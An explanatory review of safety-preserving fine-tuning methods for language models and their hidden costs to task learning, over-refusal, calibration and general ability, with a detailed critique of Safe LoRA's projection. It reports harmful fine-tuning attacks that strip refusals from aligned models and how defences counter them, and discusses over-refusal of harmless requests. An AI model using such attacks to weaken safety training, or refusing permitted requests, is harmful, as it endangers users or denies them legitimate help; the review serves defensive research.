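# Hidden capability costs of safety-preserving fine-tuning methods

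## What are safety-preserving fine-tuning methods, and what could they cost?

Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods are techniques for adapting a language model to a new task without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. Some change the training procedure, some the data, and some the finished weights. Researchers have proposed dozens since 2023, and the papers introducing them usually report that the adapted model loses little or no usefulness. That claim is hard to check because a model can lose usefulness in several ways, and a single test score will reflect only some of them.

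### Aligned models, fine-tuning and LoRA

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. At this stage it only continues text, and little stops it from continuing a dangerous request with a dangerous answer. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on human judgements of its own answers, until it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. In the literature on fine-tuning, an "aligned model" is one that has been through this second stage and is ready for someone to adapt.

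Fine-tuning adapts an aligned model to a new task by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, such as maths problems with worked solutions or customer letters with replies. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example answers more probable. This objective does not include preserving refusals, so training will change the weights that produce them if those weights are also useful for the new task.

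Full fine-tuning may alter every weight, which is expensive in a model with billions of them. A cheaper technique, now very common, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (the name is short for low-rank adaptation). The weights of one layer form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns an update to it, which it builds as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

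Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the aligned one. With r = 2, B and A together hold 49,152 numbers, compared with about 151 million in a full 12,288-by-12,288 matrix, the size Hu and colleagues discuss for GPT-3. They found that ranks as low as one or two could be enough. Adding BA to W₀ after training lets the model run at its original speed. Several safety methods instead keep BA separate and edit it.

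### How harmless data can weaken refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, meaning the share of answers with the worst score, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary instruction set, raised the rates to 12.1% and 23.9%. A hundred explicitly harmful examples did much more damage, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 91.8%, but the Alpaca result shows that users can weaken a model's safety without intending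 to.

The effect persists with different models and with LoRA. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though again less than harmful data did.

Harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusal, however. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports on four small Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on five harmless datasets for five passes. Harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two and then fell back. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they began, and Qwen-3-4B, which gave harmful answers to 27% of the prompts before fine-tuning, tended to become safer. Only the smallest Llama got worse on average. Some of the apparent damage came from errors by Llama Guard,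 the automated judge. A model trained to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter answered harmful prompts the same way, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Harmless fine-tuning can still weaken refusal, sometimes badly, but the measured effect depends on the model, the data, the length of training and the judge.

Why fine-tuning weakens safety training remains an open question. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gathers the main proposals: safety training may act mostly on the first few words of an answer, it may reside in a small fraction of the weights, or the aligned model may sit in a "safe basin", a region of possible weights within which refusals survive. On this last account, fine-tuning damages safety when the best weights for the task lie outside the basin. If that is right, any method that keeps the model inside the basin could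 also keep it from performing the task as well as it otherwise would.

### The methods, sorted by when they act

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and sorts the defences by when they are applied. Apart from attempts to clean the original training text, there are three such stages.

*Before fine-tuning*, a developer can harden the aligned model so that later training weakens its safety less. One early method, Vaccine, searches for the small perturbation of the model's internal representations that would most damage its safe answers, and trains the model to give those answers anyway. Other methods simulate a few steps of harmful fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that those steps have little effect. The developer does this once, and every later user gets the hardened model, including users whose fine-tuning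 data would have done no harm.

*During fine-tuning*, the available tools are constraints and extra data.

- Regularization adds a term to the training objective that grows as the model moves away from the aligned model, whether in its weights or, as with the KL penalty, in its output probabilities.
- Replay mixes stored examples of safe or general behaviour into the task data; when Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate came down from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%.

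*After fine-tuning*, one can repair the weights.

- Projection keeps only the part of the learned update that lies in directions thought compatible with refusal, as *Safe LoRA* (2024) does with the finished LoRA matrices.
- Pruning sets to zero those weights, or those parts of the update, that seem responsible for harmful answers.
- Merging combines the fine-tuned weights with those of a safer model, in every layer or, as in *SafeMERGE* (2025), only in selected ones.

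The methods are grouped by when they are applied, so the same idea can appear in more than one group. Projection, for instance, can also be used during training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first collects the activations that harmful prompts produce in each layer, then restricts the LoRA update to directions that have no effect on those activations. It doesn't limit how much the update can change within the remaining directions.

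### Why to expect a cost

Fine-tuning teaches a model by changing its weights. Every method above prevents, dilutes or reverses some of these changes to preserve refusal, but the same changes may also help the model learn the new task.

Zhang and colleagues define the aim as finding the weight update with the lowest loss on the task while keeping the model's response to every harmful prompt within a small distance ε of the aligned model's response. Adding such a constraint can only raise the minimum loss or leave it unchanged. This does not prove that the fine-tuned model will be worse, since the argument concerns loss on the training data, and a constraint that stops a model from memorizing its examples may improve its score on new ones. The constraint may also have no effect if the task is unrelated to harmful prompts. But real methods cannot enforce it on every harmful prompt, so they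 use a sample of prompts or limit how far the weights may move, which can restrict changes that have no connection with safety.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of preserving safety during fine-tuning. The first keeps the model's loss low on a set of safety examples. This conflicts with learning the task mainly where the safety examples and the task data contain similar prompts but call for different answers. Task performance suffered least on a code-editing dataset, which overlapped little with the paper's general-purpose alignment data. The second method keeps the model's weights close to those of the aligned model, which restricts everything the model might learn. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, this method preserved safety well but reduced task performance more than the first.

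Repairing the weights after fine-tuning can avoid a capability cost only if the harmful part of what the model learned can be removed separately. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then deleted from the resulting update the directions in which alignment training had originally moved the weights most. As they deleted more, both harmfulness and maths accuracy fell. Deleting randomly chosen directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but lowered accuracy more slowly. The alignment directions appear to be ones along which any change has a large effect, good or bad. The result covers only linear subspaces of this kind in models of at most seven billion parameters, and a better way of picking out the harmful part might still do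 better. Even so, a claim to have removed the harm and kept all of the skill needs evidence.

Developers of these methods know this tension from practice. *Safe LoRA* uses a threshold to determine how many layers it projects, and *SafeMERGE* reports that lower thresholds, which leave more layers unchanged, preserve task performance but limit the safety gain. Huang and colleagues give the same tension as one reason companies that sell fine-tuning do not usually repeat safety training on a customer's finished model, since doing so could harm the task performance the customer paid for.

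### Five places where a cost can appear

The model may do worse **on the task it was fine-tuned for** than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers are most likely to check for this loss. The survey by Huang and colleagues includes "stability" in the goal of a defence, meaning that performance on the user's task should be the same or similar with the defence as without it.

**Plasticity** is a model's ability to learn a task that requires behaviour unlike what it does now. It needs separate attention because many test tasks require little new behaviour. If an aligned model can already classify film reviews, a method that barely changes the weights may pass a film-review test with no visible loss, then fail on a task that requires the model to behave differently. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this trade-off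 for the KL penalty, which at a high setting prevents both forgetting and new learning.

**Over-refusal** occurs when a model declines harmless requests. Researchers test for it mainly with requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Tests that use only harmful prompts cannot detect it, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The XSTest benchmark therefore combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both over-refusal and the more familiar failure to refuse as forms of safety drift.

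**Calibration** is how closely a model's confidence, whether stated or computed from its output probabilities, matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Two fine-tuned models can be equally accurate while one is far more confident in its mistakes. Users who rely on confidence to decide which answers to check will notice this difference, even if accuracy benchmarks don't measure it.

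**General ability.** This covers everything the model could already do and was not being fine-tuned for, including its knowledge, reasoning, coding and conversation. A loss of general ability is called a safety tax. The term comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), a study of reasoning models in which safety training restored refusals but lowered reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) extends the term to general performance, and this broader sense is useful for any ability lost through making or keeping a model safe. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop from the model's score before safety training, which works when safety training is the only change. But fine-tuning for a task can itself damage other abilities, so the fair comparison for a safety-preserving method is with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.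 A method that limits how far the weights move could preserve more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Share of gain retained

Even for the first of these costs, the plain task score, there is more than one way to report the same result. Suppose, to invent a case, that an aligned model answers 40% of a set of test questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raises this to 60%, and fine-tuning with a safety method raises it to 55%. One can say that the method costs five points, which sounds negligible. But nobody fine-tunes a model in order to get the 40% it started with. The purpose was the improvement, and the right question is how much of the improvement is left:

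share of gain retained = (score with the method − score before fine-tuning) ÷ (score of ordinary fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning)

In the example this is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 75%. "Only five points lost" and "a quarter of the benefit lost" both describe the result accurately, but the first is relative to the whole score and the second to the 20 points that fine-tuning added.

The same five-point loss can represent very different shares of the gain from fine-tuning, depending on the starting score. If the model had begun at 10%, the same two final scores would mean that the method kept 90% of the gain. If it had begun at 55%, the method would have kept none of the gain, and the user could have had the same accuracy without fine-tuning. If it had begun at 58%, the method would have left it worse than it started, and the share would be negative.

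The measure is unreliable when ordinary fine-tuning adds only a point or two, because the denominator is then tiny and random variation between runs can swing the share from nothing to more than 100%. It is most informative when fine-tuning teaches the model something substantial. It also needs three scores: the model's score before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after safety-preserving fine-tuning. Comparisons between rival safety methods supply only the last kind. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that on GSM8K their method brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to 28.0% accuracy, against 26.0% for an earlier method, AsFT. Readers can tell from this which method did better on the task, but not how much of the benefit of fine-tuning either one kept.

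## What do papers on these methods count as utility?

Most papers on safety-preserving fine-tuning measure utility as accuracy on the new task. A typical method is SPF, which removes whatever conflicts with safety from each training step. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that SPF "consistently maintains downstream task performance". This covers one of the five possible capability losses, and how well it does so depends on the task. Researchers in this field tend to choose the same few tasks.

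### The usual tests

Three datasets recur in these papers. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In AG News, it assigns short news items to one of four topics: world, sport, business, or science and technology. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems that require several steps of arithmetic, and the usual score depends only on whether the final number is right.

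*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses all three to test PACT, a KL penalty on only about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) typical of refusals, such as "I" and "cannot". Zhang and colleagues also use all three to test their projection method, GuardSpace. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) uses SST-2, GSM8K and a coding task to test replay and regularization methods borrowed from research on learning tasks in sequence.

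SST-2 is quick and easy to score, but it requires very little learning. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labels 87% of the sentences correctly before any fine-tuning. In the GuardSpace experiments, ordinary fine-tuning raises Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 29% to 94.5%, but most of what the model learns is probably to answer with one of the two expected words. Guessing between them would give about 50%, so a model that scores 29% is probably often replying in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept, rather than misjudging the reviews.

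AG News has four possible answers instead of two, but otherwise the same weakness. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 83% and reaches about 90%.

GSM8K is a better test because guessing almost never produces the right number, but how much fine-tuning improves accuracy depends on the model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 57% to 82%, so a safety method that impeded learning could lower the score considerably. For Gemma-2-9B-IT the gain was about two points, and in the GuardSpace experiments ordinary fine-tuning lowered the same model's accuracy from 77.2% to 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's earlier training had already prepared it well for such problems and that fine-tuning on a small training set disturbed this. Since there was no gain for a safety method to retain, a good score in that setting is not evidence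 that the method lets a model learn.

None of these tasks suits a model that writes summaries or holds conversations, because many answers are acceptable. Researchers who fine-tune for summarization often use ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE is reproducible and requires no judge, but a summary that reverses the meaning of its source by dropping the word "not" scores almost as well as a correct one.

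MT-Bench and AlpacaEval test conversation. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and a strong language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a judge model chooses between the tested model's answer and a reference answer. Either can reveal a general decline in helpfulness that SST-2 would miss, but both are coarse measures. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each of its eight categories, and judge models tend to favour longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval's developers later added a correction for length. Neither benchmark was designed to measure over-refusal or calibration.

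### Five papers compared

The table compares the two papers just described with three others. Two of these, *SafeMERGE* and *RefusalGuard*, appeared in the previous section. *RefusalGuard* freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its internal activations, with a penalty on edits in directions linked to refusal. The fifth paper, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), presents WSR-Tune. This method rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates, chosen so that safety-relevant information falls into a small share of the numbers. It then freezes those numbers and trains the rest.

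| Paper and method | Tasks used for fine-tuning | Size of test set | General benchmarks | Over-refusal | Calibration | Repeated runs (seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, PACT | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K | Not stated; scores suggest 872, 1,000 and 1,319 | None | Not measured | Not measured | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, GuardSpace | SST-2, AG News, GSM8K | Not stated; scores suggest 872, 1,000 and 500 | None | Not measured | Not measured | None reported |
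| *SafeMERGE* | GSM8K, PubMedQA, three telecom sets | Standard test sets; a fifth of each telecom set | IFEval, MMLU | Not measured | Not measured | None reported |
| *RefusalGuard* | GSM8K, MedQA, OpenOrca; also ten harmful examples | Not stated | GSM8K, OpenOrca and ARC, after the harmful examples only | Not measured | Not measured | None reported |
| Kim and colleagues, WSR-Tune | GSM8K, MATH, MedQA, ARC-Challenge, AG News | Not in the main text; scores suggest 1,319 for GSM8K and 5,000 for MATH | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |

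The suggested test set sizes are inferred from the published percentages. For example, nearly all of the GuardSpace accuracies on GSM8K are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 questions. The standard GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions.

An evaluation can include many tasks without measuring whether fine-tuning on one task harms performance on the others. Kim and colleagues cover grade-school maths, competition maths (MATH), medical examination questions (MedQA), school science (ARC-Challenge) and news topics, a wider range than most. But in the main text they score each fine-tuned model only on the task it has just learned, so those scores can't show whether a model trained on maths became worse at medicine. PACT and GuardSpace score their models the same way.

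*SafeMERGE* measures utility more broadly. Besides maths, it covers biomedical questions (PubMedQA) and three telecom datasets. Another language model grades the telecom answers by comparing them with reference answers. The paper also reports scores on two general tests for every model fine-tuned on maths or biomedicine. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The paper includes these scores for rival methods too, so readers can compare every method with ordinary fine-tuning.

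However, one of its four models could not have shown a loss on MMLU. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 23.6% before fine-tuning. Every version of that model scored near chance, between 22.9% and 23.6%, so the stable scores are no evidence that it kept its knowledge. The other three models started between 63% and 69%, so a loss would have been visible.

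*RefusalGuard* also tests several abilities, but its results are hard to interpret. In the main experiment, the models are fine-tuned on only ten harmful examples, so the scores on GSM8K, OpenOrca and ARC show which abilities the models keep after fine-tuning, not what they can learn. In the experiments with harmless data, the models do learn a task, but each model is tested only on the task it was trained on.

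The tests in *RefusalGuard* are also questionable. The paper scores OpenOrca by exact match, although OpenOrca is a large training collection of instructions and model-written answers, and many of the instructions have no single correct answer. Its citations for OpenOrca and ARC are to different benchmarks with similar names, the first about diagnosing software failures and the second about abstract puzzles. On GSM8K, the exact-match scores are higher than the accuracy scores for every model and method, which would be impossible if both came from the same answers, because the paper defines exact match as the stricter measure.

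None of the four papers with complete entries in the table measures over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues used OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, but only as one possible source of prompts for constructing their projection. *RefusalGuard* reports a "refusal" score, where higher is better, but calculates it only from harmful prompts. The paper acknowledges that a method could preserve refusal trivially by damaging a model's general responsiveness, and offers the utility benchmarks as a check against this. Those benchmarks would catch a model that refused everything, but they could miss over-refusal in a model that solved maths problems normally, since GSM8K contains nothing that resembles a harmful request.

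The papers' utility measures also omit calibration. Wang and colleagues use the term "calibration" for a component that adjusts the reference probabilities used in the penalty during training, but they did not test whether the finished model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### How much the task scores can support

Even as measures of task learning alone, these scores have limits. One is that some papers don't report how the models scored before fine-tuning. The PACT and GuardSpace papers and *SafeMERGE* all report scores before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and with the method, so readers can calculate the share of the gain that the method retains. *RefusalGuard* gives no utility score for the models before fine-tuning, nor do Kim and colleagues in their main text.

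Kim and colleagues instead give each method a single score, the change in task accuracy plus the reduction in attack success rate, both relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success rate. A method that lowered accuracy by ten points and attack success rate by eleven would score higher than ordinary fine-tuning, even if those ten points were all the customer had gained from fine-tuning.

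Small test sets are another limit. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, chance in the choice of questions gives the measured accuracy a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

GuardSpace scores 28.0% on 500 GSM8K questions, which gives a standard error of about two points. Its lead over AsFT is the same size, or ten questions. Because both methods were tested on the same questions, the comparison is somewhat more reliable than the standard error suggests, but a ten-question difference is still weak evidence that models learn better with one method than the other.

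Training also adds randomness, since a second run with a different seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples) produces a slightly different model. None of the four papers with complete entries reports repeated runs, but the GuardSpace experiments give a rough idea of the variation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with ordinary LoRA five times, raising the share of harmful examples from zero to 20%. Accuracy was 24.6%, 27.2%, 23.8%, 22.4% and 24.6%, in that order. These results show no trend but vary by almost five points, which is more than many of the utility differences between safety methods.

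Researchers can also make scores look slightly too good by choosing a method's settings on the test data. In an appendix, *SafeMERGE* describes this as standard practice and says that all the methods it compares did the same, partly because the common safety benchmarks have no separate data for tuning. To check the effect, *SafeMERGE* chose the threshold for one model on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest, which gave nearly the same threshold and consistent scores. This is reassuring for that model on GSM8K, but the paper did not repeat the check for the other models or the rival methods.

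A less obvious problem is that many utility scores come from fine-tuning on deliberately contaminated data. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones, and Zhang and colleagues on 900 and 100. That makes sense for testing a defence against an attacker, but most customers have no harmful examples in their data and need to know how much the method lowers utility when they fine-tune on clean data.

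PACT may lose more utility when the fine-tuning data is clean. With 10% harmful data, it scored 89.1% on AG News against 89.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, a gap of 0.8 points. With clean data, the scores were 88.6% and 90.9%, a gap of 2.3 points. The model started at 83.2%, so PACT kept about 88% of ordinary fine-tuning's gain in the contaminated run and 70% in the clean one. These are single runs on what seem to be 1,000 questions, so the difference could be chance. Still, the clean run is the relevant one for an ordinary customer, and Wang and colleagues report it for only one task and one model. Zhang and colleagues also give clean-data results for only one task and one model, while *SafeMERGE* uses harmless task data throughout.

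### Is it enough to test the task?

Narrow tests can be reasonable. Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes a model to sort incoming letters by department, and the model outputs only a label. If the model has forgotten some chemistry, the company has lost nothing it needs, so a lower MMLU score would be a poor reason to reject an otherwise good method.

Shared tests also let researchers compare methods. Wang and colleagues took their measures from earlier papers, as did Zhang and colleagues, and *SafeMERGE* justifies its choice of models and datasets by saying that previous studies used them. A researcher who chose entirely new tasks would have to rerun every rival method on them, and *SafeMERGE* notes that fine-tuning and safety-testing more models on more tasks takes considerable computing power.

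The insurance example is weak because the company has little use for a safety-preserving method. A model that can only output the name of a department can't explain how to build a weapon. Preserving refusal matters when people can type whatever they like and the model answers in free text. Those people will also ask about things outside the task, some of their harmless questions will sound alarming, and they will have to decide which answers to trust. General ability, over-refusal and calibration therefore also matter in most of the conditions that make refusal worth preserving.

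Some of these costs can also arise within a single task. A medical assistant that has become overcautious about drug doses fails at its own job, but a test with only exam questions might not reveal this. Even the insurance company would care about calibration if it sent the letters with low-confidence labels to a human clerk.

Comparability is a good reason to keep SST-2 and GSM8K, but it doesn't justify using only those two benchmarks. *SafeMERGE* kept a shared task and added two general tests, which it ran on its own method and all its rivals. When a developer applies a method before fine-tuning, a customer's interest in one task can't justify a narrow test either, because later customers will want the hardened model for different tasks.

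## How does Safe LoRA's projection work, and what did its authors find?

Safe LoRA repairs a LoRA update after fine-tuning. It needs only the published weights of two models, with no data or further training, and later papers often use it as a baseline. *Safe LoRA* reports that the method greatly reduces the safety risks of fine-tuning "while maintaining utility". The projection doesn't do quite what its name suggests to an update, which matters when judging the claim about utility.

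### The algorithm

The method treats each weight matrix separately. It starts by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned model:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

For Llama-2, the aligned model is the chat version and the unaligned model is the base version, which has only learned to continue text. The developers also tried making an unaligned model themselves, by fine-tuning on a few harmful samples, and got almost the same harmfulness scores. They therefore use the official base model by default, since anyone can download it. V contains everything that the second stage of training changed in the matrix, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. That its directions have to do with safety in particular is an assumption. (GuardSpace, described earlier, builds its projector from the model's activations instead.)

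The next step turns V into a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of an update lying in certain directions and removes the rest. The exact formula is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. Computing the inverse is slow, so the developers also propose a faster version:

C = VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖_F

Here ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V. Generating C took 0.0086 seconds on an H100 processor, while Ĉ took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long. For fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the paper's main results match those it lists for C, the fast version.

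Safe LoRA then multiplies the finished update, ΔW = BA, by C and measures how far this has turned it. The measure is the cosine similarity

cos(ΔW, CΔW) = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ ÷ (‖ΔW‖_F × ‖CΔW‖_F)

where ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means that the direction has not changed at all. If the value is below a threshold τ, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves the update alone. Because CΔW equals (CB)A, the result is still a LoRA update of the same rank, with only B altered.

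The developers applied LoRA to the query and value attention matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. This makes 64 updates, each of which the paper calls a layer. In the main summarization experiment, Safe LoRA projected seven of them, or 11%, at a threshold of 0.35. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its layers projected, which the developers attributed to its weaker alignment. A user can also ignore the threshold and project a fixed number of layers, or all of them.

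### What the formulas imply

The paper does not draw the consequences below. They are derivations from its formulas.

Suppose that V is square and invertible. Then (VᵀV)⁻¹ equals V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and the exact formula becomes

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

which is the identity matrix. Multiplying by it changes nothing, so the cosine is 1, no layer falls below the threshold, and the "repaired" model is simply the fine-tuned one. This is not a far-fetched case. The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns, and the difference between two separately stored versions of such a matrix will usually be invertible unless alignment training was confined to a limited set of directions. In other words, if alignment moved the matrix at least slightly in every direction, the space that the exact projector preserves is the whole space.

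The developers' own result with the exact formula doesn't fit the idea that the projector is an identity matrix, which would have left the model's harmfulness score unchanged. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 4.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is safer. The exact projector reduced the score to 1.18.

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Its printed code computes only the fast version, and *SafeMERGE*, which adopts Safe LoRA's test for finding unsafe layers, also uses the fast formula. The discrepancy may come from numerical error. If V is very small in some directions, VᵀV is close to having no inverse, and limited-precision arithmetic may give a result far from the identity. Alternatively, V may actually lack some directions. Both explanations are guesses, and anyone with the original code and weights could test them by checking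 how far Ĉ is from the identity.

A related experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues shows how a genuine projector behaves. They fully fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41, and then kept only the part of the update that lay in the leading directions of V. Keeping 99% of the directions reduced the score only to 3.15, while keeping 1% reduced it to 1.81. But applying the same 1% projection to a model fine-tuned on maths problems reduced its accuracy from 30% to 21%, close to the 20% it had before fine-tuning. The projector restored nearly all of the original safety only by removing nearly all of the update, and this also removed most of the maths gain. The data and type of fine-tuning differ from those in *Safe LoRA*, so this result can't settle what happened there, but it is what we would expect from the algebra.

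The fast version has a different problem. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly the matrix acts along it. A true projector multiplies the part of an update in each direction by either 1 or 0. The fast version multiplies it by

σ² ÷ ‖V‖_F

which can be any number from zero upwards. The squares of the singular values add up to ‖V‖_F². So if V has n equal singular values, each squared value is ‖V‖_F² ÷ n, and the factor for every direction is

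‖V‖_F ÷ n

When the singular values are unequal, this is still the average factor over the n directions.

For a square matrix, ‖V‖_F ÷ n also equals the typical (root-mean-square) change that alignment made to a single weight. For example, if alignment changed each weight in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by about 0.001 (an invented figure), ‖V‖_F would be about 4.1 and the average factor would be 0.001, so the method would remove nearly all of an update spread evenly over the directions. If the same overall change lay along only one direction, the factor for that direction would be 4.1, and the method would enlarge that part of the update. The real effect depends on the size of V and its singular values, and the paper reports neither.

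The similarity test can't detect such shrinkage because cosine similarity measures only direction. If all the singular values were equal, C would shrink the update without changing its direction, so the cosine would be 1 and Safe LoRA would leave that layer alone unless the user had chosen to project every layer. The test selects layers whose singular values are uneven enough for C to change the update's direction.

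The test also ignores the sign of the update. Reversing ΔW also reverses CΔW, so the cosine stays the same. An update that undid part of alignment training would therefore get the same score as the opposite update, which would reinforce it. The paper's hypothesis is that a low score marks an update that endangers safety. But a harmless update can also score low, and the user can then lose performance to a repair that the layer didn't need.

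A later result is consistent with Safe LoRA deleting most of the fine-tuning update. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K maths problems mixed with harmful examples. Without Safe LoRA, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%; with it, accuracy was only 13.5%. The scores alone can't prove deletion, since a projection that distorted the update could also have erased the gain.

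### The original results

The developers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma. They measured safety with Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions and GPT-4 scoring. The harmfulness scores below are GPT-4's average ratings, not the share of unsafe answers. They measured utility with MT-Bench after fine-tuning on harmful examples or on Alpaca, and with ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. The final two columns show Safe LoRA's effects on utility and safety.

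| Model | Fine-tuning data | Utility test | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Share of gain retained | Harmfulness score, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 100 harmful examples | MT-Bench | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 | No gain | 4.66 → 1.06 |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | MT-Bench | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 | No gain | 2.25 → 1.09 |
| Llama-2 | Summaries and harmful examples | ROUGE-1 | 34% | 50.66% | 49.79% | 95% | 2.63 → 1.30 |
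| Llama-2 | Summaries only | ROUGE-1 | 34% | 49.57% | 50.96% | 109% | 1.27 → 1.06 |
| Llama-3 | 100 harmful examples | MT-Bench | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 | Below zero | 4.64 → 1.10 |
| Llama-3 | Summaries and harmful examples | ROUGE-1 | 28.66% | 49.37% | 49.04% | 98% | 1.65 → 1.27 |
| Llama-3 | Summaries only | ROUGE-1 | 28.66% | 49.04% | 47.64% | 93% | 1.16 → 1.15 |
| Gemma | Summaries and harmful examples | ROUGE-1 | 32.38% | 49.95% | 46.49% | 80% | 3.80 → 2.21 |

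The experiment with 100 harmful examples produced the most striking numbers but is the least informative about how much capability the projection removes. In this test, the developers projected every layer, and the resulting Llama-2 model scored almost the same as the original, with 6.34 against 6.31 on MT-Bench and 1.055 against 1.058 for harmfulness. But the training data contained nothing a user would want the model to learn, so the ideal repair would have been to discard the whole fine-tuning update, which would have produced the original model's scores.

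Llama-3 shows the same pattern. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised its MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA brought it back down to 5.05. The developers call this utility unsatisfactory and attribute it to the model's low original score. That explanation makes sense if the projection removes most of the update, because the model would then return to roughly its original performance whether fine-tuning had improved it or made it worse.

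Llama-2 showed no gain on MT-Bench from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Its score fell from 6.31 to 5.06 with LoRA, and Safe LoRA recovered about half of the loss, reaching 5.62. In a separate comparison of the two projection formulas, the paper reports a score of 6.35 for Safe LoRA after Alpaca but does not explain how the runs differed. If the developers projected more layers in that comparison, the higher score would again reflect the performance of the untouched model.

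So the summaries are the only data in the paper from which the models clearly learned a task. The developers trained on 1,000 examples, added the 100 harmful ones in some runs, and tested on 200 held-out dialogues. For Llama-2, Safe LoRA kept about 95% of the gain in ROUGE-1 and halved the harmfulness score. This is a good result. Safe LoRA projected only seven of the 64 updates, so the result holds even if the projection nearly deleted those seven. In that case, though, setting them to zero would have worked about as well. The paper doesn't test this, so readers can't tell whether the projection contributes anything beyond the choice of layers.

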